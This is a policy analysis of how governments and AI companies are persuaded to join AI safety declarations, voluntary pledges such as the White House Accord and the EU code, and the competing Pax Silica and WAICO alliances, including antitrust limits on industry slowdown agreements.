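Even if banks don't react much to the lists, governments clearly fear them. They hire consultants to prepare for reviews and pass laws to avoid being listed. A threat can work as long as people believe it, as the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs probably did in South Korea. But the threat weakens if governments notice that listed countries lose little.

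FATF's judgments are influential partly because they don't depend on alliances. According to Zerden, Morse counted at least 18 official US allies that had been on the grey list, and a European Commission attempt at a similar list failed in 2019. No comparable body rates countries on how they regulate advanced AI. Banks also avoid dirty money because regulators can fine them for handling it, whereas an AI investor faces no such penalty for investing in a country that has ignored a summit declaration.

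### What it cost to refuse an AI declaration

The first AI summit was a weak test of reputational pressure because the host chose the guests. New Zealand joined the original 28 countries and the EU in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In return, the text left countries free to classify risks according to their own laws and circumstances, and committed them mainly to research and further talks.

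At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments went further and planned to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. The list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. China took part in the discussions in person. In the announcement, the British government gave no reason for China's absence from the list and said it looked forward to working with China again, so staying out brought no public rebuke.

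A smaller group of leaders met separately in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU, all democracies or close American partners. In their declaration, also published by the UK government, the leaders promise to promote democratic values. This language helps like-minded governments agree but gives China an easy reason to stay away.

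The clearest refusals came at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the statement but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries behind the statement on the day, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement dealt largely with access, sustainability and the public interest, and did not include the thresholds planned in Seoul. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada links AI to the UN's development goals and to open models.

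The American government gave no official reason for not signing the Paris summit statement, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. Experts quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggested that the administration might have seen the call for inclusive AI and international frameworks as ideological bias. Britain objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

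If Britain's stated reasons were the real ones, a text that satisfied Britain would have been even less acceptable to the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, doubted the British explanation, telling the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

Refusing to sign harmed Britain only slightly. Critics at home included the fact-checking charity Full Fact, which published *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision five months later, the minister, Twycross (2025), replied in nearly the same words the government had used in February and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. No trading partner or investor is known to have penalized either country.

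A year later both countries endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) reports that the list of endorsers has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Those countries make up nearly half the world's states, well above the one-third threshold from Finnemore and Sikkink. Iran and Russia signed alongside the United States, according to MeriTalk.

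Many different governments could sign the declaration because it committed them to little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The signatories mostly "take note" of platforms, guides and principles that others may use if they wish. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) presents the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation. But at the same summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, so the American position had changed much less than the text.

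Even so, more than two dozen countries attended the summit without endorsing the declaration, based on the total of about 118 participating countries given in Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley, are not on the ministry's list. With so many others not signing, a government could avoid doing so without drawing much attention.

### Military AI

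Governments have signed separate declarations on the military use of AI, which the main summits mostly did not address. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The United States then promoted its own political declaration. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not. China also declined to support a more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 states backed at a second conference, in Seoul in September 2024. At a third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending accepted its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

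| Text | States | United States | China | What signatories agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | General call for responsible use |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Research on frontier risks and more talks |
| American declaration, military, 2023 | 58 (late 2024) | Yes | No | Principles for military use, such as testing and human responsibility |
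| Seoul, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Plan for thresholds of severe risk |
| Seoul, military, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Global dialogue and wider access |
| A Coruña, military, 2026 | 35 | No | No | 20 principles |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Taking note of voluntary initiatives |

The United States and China signed the same text only three times, and those three texts were among the least specific. But the United States signed every text before 2025 and fewer afterward, so the change of president probably mattered as much as the wording. China's decisions may also have depended on who was hosting.

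At A Coruña, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals move ahead. Disapproval from 35 states did not remove that fear. China declined the Seoul blueprint, but two months later, in November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A promise from the United States, China's main rival, addressed China's own security in a way that the approval of 60 other states could not.

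### Whether voters care who else joins

Democratic governments may care about their standing abroad mainly because voters do. Most of the experimental evidence on this concerns climate agreements. In a 2013 study by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compared hypothetical agreements with different terms. They were more likely to support an agreement if it included more countries, cost less, and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

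Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for limiting a country's use of fossil fuels only if other countries did the same. But many people were willing to criticize polluters publicly or impose sanctions on them, especially if they were breaking a treaty. In later experiments about the Paris climate agreement, they found that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying with it.

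People therefore seem to prefer broad agreements without insisting that their own country wait for everyone else. This may not hold for AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays more for energy, but a country that restricts AI alone might also expect a rival to gain a military advantage. Voters who would accept higher energy bills could well refuse that risk. There is little direct evidence on this. Researchers could collect it by describing the same AI treaty to different groups of Americans, with China as a member for some groups but not others, and repeating the experiment in several countries.

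Polls suggest that the public worries about AI. In a 2025 American survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. But the question was not about a treaty or its members.

Public support also has to affect how people vote. In an American survey experiment published in 2022, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that about two thirds of respondents favored joining the nuclear ban treaty, but support fell after they heard arguments against it. No American president has come close to signing the treaty, and none has lost an election over it.

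### Attaching a cost to absence

Concern for its reputation alone can lead a government to join an agreement when it gives up little by joining and would stand out by staying out. Most of the countries that joined the nuclear ban or endorsed the New Delhi declaration were in this position, and most countries without a frontier AI developer would be too. Sponsors could bring many of them into an AI agreement with little more than regional diplomacy, as long as the duties were light.

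If joining requires a real sacrifice, someone usually has to penalize governments that stay out. Banks did this for FATF, or at least governments believed they did. An AI agreement could copy this by having an independent body regularly publish assessments of how countries regulate advanced AI. The assessments would need to reach people who make financial decisions, such as those who lend to or insure large data centers.

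Such a list would probably have a modest effect. If a country borrowed $10 billion to build data centers and a poor rating raised its interest rate by half a percentage point, it would pay an extra $50 million a year, which could be more than a competent regulator costs to run. That would give the government good reason to set one up. But $50 million would not persuade a government to give up training frontier models, since a single frontier developer now spends billions on computing every quarter. The American and Chinese governments could also help their companies raise money at home, even if an international body rated their countries poorly.

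## Getting AI companies to sign

If governments wrote an AI treaty's limits into national law, companies would have to obey them. But so far, most specific promises about frontier AI have come from the companies themselves, and persuading a company to sign differs from persuading a state.

### How a company's choice differs from a state's

Companies have a reason to sign a pledge early, either to help shape a future law or to make one seem unnecessary. Unlike a state, which can avoid a treaty's obligations by not joining, a company that refuses a pledge may later face a law with the same requirements.

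A company also depends on customers, researchers and investors, who can quickly switch to a rival, resign or sell their shares. These groups may want different things. A hospital that buys an AI service may welcome an outside audit, while a shareholder may worry that the audit will delay the next model.

Companies also care a great deal about whether a rule binds their rivals. Suppose a safety test costs a company $200 million and delays its new model by a month. If its rivals skip the test, they take $500 million of its sales during that month, so signing costs it $700 million. If the rule delays every rival's model too, customers have no better model to switch to, and the cost falls to about $200 million. The company may therefore support an industry-wide rule that it would oppose if the rule applied only to itself.

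Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modeled a race of this kind between two developers. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, but a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. If the prize is large enough,

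precautions are better for both developers when the chance of disaster > 1 − 1/*s*

developers tend to choose precautions by themselves when it is > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, these limits are 50% and about 83%. Within this range, two developers tend to skip precautions even though both would do better if neither did, so a rule that binds both would help them.

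Promising to be careful as long as the rival is careful did not help in this model, probably because a reckless developer still wins the prize. A careful developer could change the outcome if it could make a reckless one stop completely, even if both had to stop. Han and colleagues also found that sanctions can hold back development that would have been worth the risk, whereas rewards for careful developers, such as shared knowledge, avoid this problem. But the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Because a real disaster could hurt everyone else too, companies have less reason to be careful than the model implies.

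### Five sets of promises

| Pledge | Signatories | Notable absentees | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | xAI | US government |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | British and South Korean governments |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Companies outside China | Industry alliance guided by a ministry |
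| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About 26, plus xAI for one chapter (August 2025) | Meta | European Commission, which can fine companies under the AI Act |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon | US government |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all four of the Western texts in full.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as another signatory the following July. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company building weaker models could have signed it without changing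 anything. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments. A company can drop such a promise without telling anyone. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a page about the commitments from its website, and after critics noticed, it said it still stood by them.

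The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to publish a plan for keeping risks below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI later joined the original 16.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organizers had approached others beforehand, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Seven months later, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic text with similar promises on testing and transparency. The domestic text covers data security and open-source models more fully than the Seoul text, but it has no thresholds that companies promise not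 to cross. Singer suggests that thresholds may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to boost the economy with AI.

The Chinese companies were probably willing to make promises but preferred a text backed by their own government. The industry alliance behind that text had organized an earlier pledge, in 2019 and 2020, which became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a pledge of this kind may be an early draft of a law. An international agreement may be easier to reach by getting governments to recognize two similar national pledges than by getting Chinese and American companies to sign the same one.

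### How the White House Accord came about

Meta seems to have written the latest American pledge, the Accord. In late September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed concerns about AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson while seated next to him at a state dinner for President Xi, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the Accord to this conversation. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped win their support. Politico's sources also called Zuckerberg the chief architect, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). All of these sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

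Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

Microsoft and Amazon had signed the three earlier Western texts, so they do not object to safety pledges in general. Meta, by contrast, had refused the EU code and then written the Accord. The EU code sets out detailed measures, and a regulator enforces the law behind it. The one-page Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

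The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the same six companies to discuss carrying out the Accord, which suggests no other company had joined. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set.

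| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

An auditor who starts at the end of December could hardly finish a serious review before the board committee meets in January, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Still, the dates let outsiders check whether each company has done specific things, which they could not do under the original text.

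### The pull of the European market

The EU code is the only one of the five backed by a law that carries large fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €100 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €3 billion.

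Signatories can use the code to show compliance. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies may receive more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. About 26 companies had signed by August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so the prospect of enforcement was enough to get them to sign.

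The code affects safety less than that number suggests. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, and many of the signatories are small companies that do not make such models. Among the companies that do, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. Both could stay in the European market because the law requires companies to comply with the act, not to sign the code. Companies would face much more pressure to sign if countries made signing a condition of selling there.

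Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". It happens most easily when following the EU's rules everywhere costs less than making a separate version for Europe. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead put about 1.5 billion users who lived outside Europe under terms governed by American law, so that the European rules would not cover them.

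Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe. Apple launched its AI features there months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models, citing European regulation. Not all of these decisions were about the AI Act, but they show that a company can give up some European sales instead of changing a product everywhere.

Safety rules for frontier models may spread more easily than rules on how products use data. A company usually trains a large model once and sells it in many countries. If it tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons before selling it in Europe, American users benefit from the same test. But the company could still release the model earlier in the United States, or use it only internally. The European market can therefore spread testing and documentation, but it is less likely to stop a company from building a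 model.

### Pressure from Washington

Governments can also force a company to act even if it has signed nothing. American export controls, for example, kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, though the president's June order on reviewing models before release calls for a voluntary framework.

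Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Accord in September, but it is not clear that the export controls were the reason. A company that has lost its best products for 19 days has good reason to stay on good terms with the government. However, Anthropic had already called for more oversight, and Meta drafted the text without having gone through anything similar. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out even though they sell a great deal to the government.

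The June episode shows that the United States could make its companies obey an international limit almost immediately. The episode may also make the companies want clear rules, because they can't plan a model's release when it depends on an official's decision rather than on tests they know in advance.

### Rankings, staff and investors

Public rankings seem to affect what companies disclose, at least for a time. A Stanford-led team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the team invited companies to submit information themselves. In 2025 it fell to about 41, though the team had changed the criteria.

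There is less evidence that rankings make companies sign pledges. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI its best grade, a C+, and graded Meta and xAI in the D range. All four signed the Accord nine months later. A low-ranked company may gain more from signing, because signing associates it with better-ranked companies without revealing how it behaves.

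On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported.

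Staff may have more influence than investors. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the company was acting irresponsibly. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that the resignation helped bring anxiety about AI into the mainstream. But the reasons Amodei gave were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face break-in. He had also signed the AI employees' petition in July, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), so the resignation was at most one influence on him.

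### Following a rival's lead

In the same essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within hours. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Companies can thus respond quickly to a rival's promise when it requires fairly little sacrifice. None of them agreed to delay a particular model.

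OpenAI made a more demanding proposal on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and move past each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models score lower. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while one that typically gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers could agree not to go below a certain score until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

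Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could stop improving how well its model predicts text and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The model might then become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers to do this.

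Two leading rivals have discussed a shared limit in public and exchanged data, but they have not agreed on what the limit should be or how to check compliance. Other companies would also have to join. In the earlier example, a company that delays a model while its rivals go ahead loses $500 million in sales, and it matters little whether those rivals are in California or China.

### Whether signatories keep their promises

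*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments. It divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

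The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the individual scores it reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

| When companies signed | Companies | Time until scoring ended | Average score |
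|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 17 months | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 15 months | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 5 months | 13.3% |

Early signers scored much higher than later ones, and two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap between the first two groups. Wang and colleagues think the promises were closer to what the first group already did. Their figures support this. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, less than the average September signer. The kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. Some later signers hardly developed models at all, so promises about protecting model weights made little sense for them.

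A company with a low score may still have kept its promises without publishing what it did, especially on security, where publishing details could help thieves. Even a high score does not show that signing made a difference, because the study did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as fulfilling them, apply to particular kinds of companies, and require each signatory to report publicly on what it has done, for example after six months.

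Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found a similar pattern among American electricity companies that volunteered in the 1990s to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Early joiners tended to make real cuts, while late joiners more often cooperated in name only. Overall, members cut their emissions no more than non-members did. Sponsors of an AI pledge should therefore expect less from later signers, unless they check what those signers do.

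The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the companies promised to publish safety plans by the Paris summit in February 2025. That spring, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted published plans from 12 of the 20 signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring its commitments. The commitments set no exact deadline for publishing such details, so neither side could settle the matter.

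### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Competing companies cannot freely agree to limit what they sell. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. An agreement to use the same safety test is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to delay models or make them less capable looks more like a cartel.

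Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking about safety for weeks, and reportedly about an industry standards body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Both may be right, since Lehane was talking about safety in general rather than limits on pace.

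Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as Musk's AI company is now called), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They built the case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

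The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. American courts generally allow a company to copy a rival's decision if it chooses to do so independently. Altman's public promise to match Anthropic's evaluators could count as an independent choice, but a private deal on release dates could not.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be holding back a risky technology rather than a safety technology, but they too would be rivals agreeing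 to limit technical progress.

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. EU law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Constantin concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

In the United States, Congress is considering an antitrust waiver for coordination on safety standards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Companies can also lobby together for a law that limits them all, because American antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government. An agreement between countries would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because if each government wrote the same limit into its own law, the companies would not need to agree with one another.

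### Do weak pledges keep laws away?

Critics suspect that companies sign weak pledges so that lawmakers will leave them alone. Signing can make financial sense even for a company that doesn't care about safety. Suppose a law would cost the company $1 billion and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $500 million. If a pledge costs $100 million and lowers the chance to 30%, the expected total falls to $400 million.

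Several facts fit this suspicion. The idea for the Accord reportedly came from a conversation about concerns over regulation. After the White House lunch, Speaker Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). On the same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI safety board with enforceable standards. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Brian Schatz, one of its sponsors, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of their profits.

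Some signatories had previously opposed oversight. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to pause an executive order on powerful AI models, while OpenAI supported the order. The order would not have required companies to obtain licenses.

But the bill might well have failed without the Accord. Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal law should also deal with the growing number of state laws. He said he was working on his own bill. Trump had called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" two weeks earlier, when Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

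The signatories also want different things. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that in June OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory model reviews and wanted Congress to build on state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supports. A company that already pays for such reviews gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. Meta may have seen the Accord as a substitute for a law, and OpenAI may have seen it as a first step towards one.

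Pledges have sometimes made laws easier to write. The safety plans that companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 became part of the EU's code the next year. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish similar plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could point to companies that already did this, which made it harder to call the rule unworkable. They could do the same with the Accord if the six companies hire their auditors on time and publish the auditors' findings.

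## When rival agreements compete for the same countries

A government that dislikes one agreement's terms can sometimes join another. In 2026 the United States and China each led an AI group that was looking for members, and in August American officials were drafting a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both. Neither group is mainly about safety, and neither limits frontier development, but a safety agreement would have to recruit many of the same countries and might face a rival of its own.

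### What each group offers and asks

The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a few partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign, according to the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The Emirates joined later. VOA reports that at the launch the State Department said it wanted to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others, and that it did not mean to isolate any one country.

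Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Reuters' *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*. In return, Washington wants them to take part in joint projects and export controls and to depend less on adversaries for minerals, chips and models. None of this is binding. The 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026 are expected to do even less. *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (Newsfile, 2026), a press release for Kazakhstan, lists the statement's three subjects as innovation-friendly regulation, cooperation on research and infrastructure, and private investment.

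China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body. Its founding agreement commits it to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its practical work is to help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine, Klerk.ru reports. None of these tasks limits what members may build.

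A limit would also fit poorly with the principle behind WAICO, which *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls "digital sovereignty". In a paper for a UN meeting in July, China wrote that all countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development. This principle reassures governments that fear foreign interference, but they could also cite it to oppose foreign inspections.

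| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Started | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 25 (October 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Main offer | Investment and a place in American-led supply chains | Technology, training and a say in a new organization |
| Main request | Cooperation on supply chains and export controls | Cooperation on AI development |
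| Membership of the other group | American officials drafted a letter ruling it out | No known objection |

Both sponsors may deliver less than members hope for. On 16 November the United States announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require licenses, except for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, the American group, but it faces the same rule as Indonesia and Brazil, which signed China's agreement. China has pointed to its open-weight models to promote WAICO, but Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its best models.

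### The letter to 35 governments

The State Department's draft letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that its purpose was to make clear that countries "can't have it both ways". Those that joined China's group would lose their place in the American one.

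The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send it or whether the wording might change. In September, Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, mentioned reports that Kazakhstan was being asked to choose, but those reports may come from the same leak. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the letter was sent.

China has publicly taken the opposite position. Its foreign ministry spokesperson said in November that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, a week after the ministry invited more countries to join WAICO. This position is easy for China to hold while nearly all the overlap consists of countries it would like to draw away from the United States. A Chinese ally applying to join Pax Silica would better test whether China means it.

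### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan was still the only country in both. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar among the countries that signed in Shanghai, but this conflicts with RUSI's and Reuters' accounts.

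Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. It can't build that industry without foreign suppliers. The country's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and its main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. In June the government signed framework agreements with the American developer Firebird for a data center that is supposed to hold 100,000 advanced chips, with planned investment of $10 billion. China supplies parts of several other layers of the country's AI industry, according to RUSI.

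Kazakhstan also has something to offer both sides. It has large reserves of the critical minerals that Washington wants to stop buying from China. It has sought influence in WAICO by offering to host the first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. The first meeting took place in Beijing instead, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

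Expulsion from a non-binding framework would probably harm Kazakhstan less than losing its American chips. Its first supercomputer was already delayed by the wait for an export license. Washington could therefore put far more pressure on Kazakhstan through export licenses than through the letter. But stopping the data center would push a supplier of minerals toward China, which may be why no such threat has become public.

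### Who joined later

WAICO gained nine signatories within about a month of its founding. Italy joined Pax Silica in July, bringing it to 25 members. If Kazakhstan is the only country in both, the two groups together have 62 members, just under a third of the world's states.

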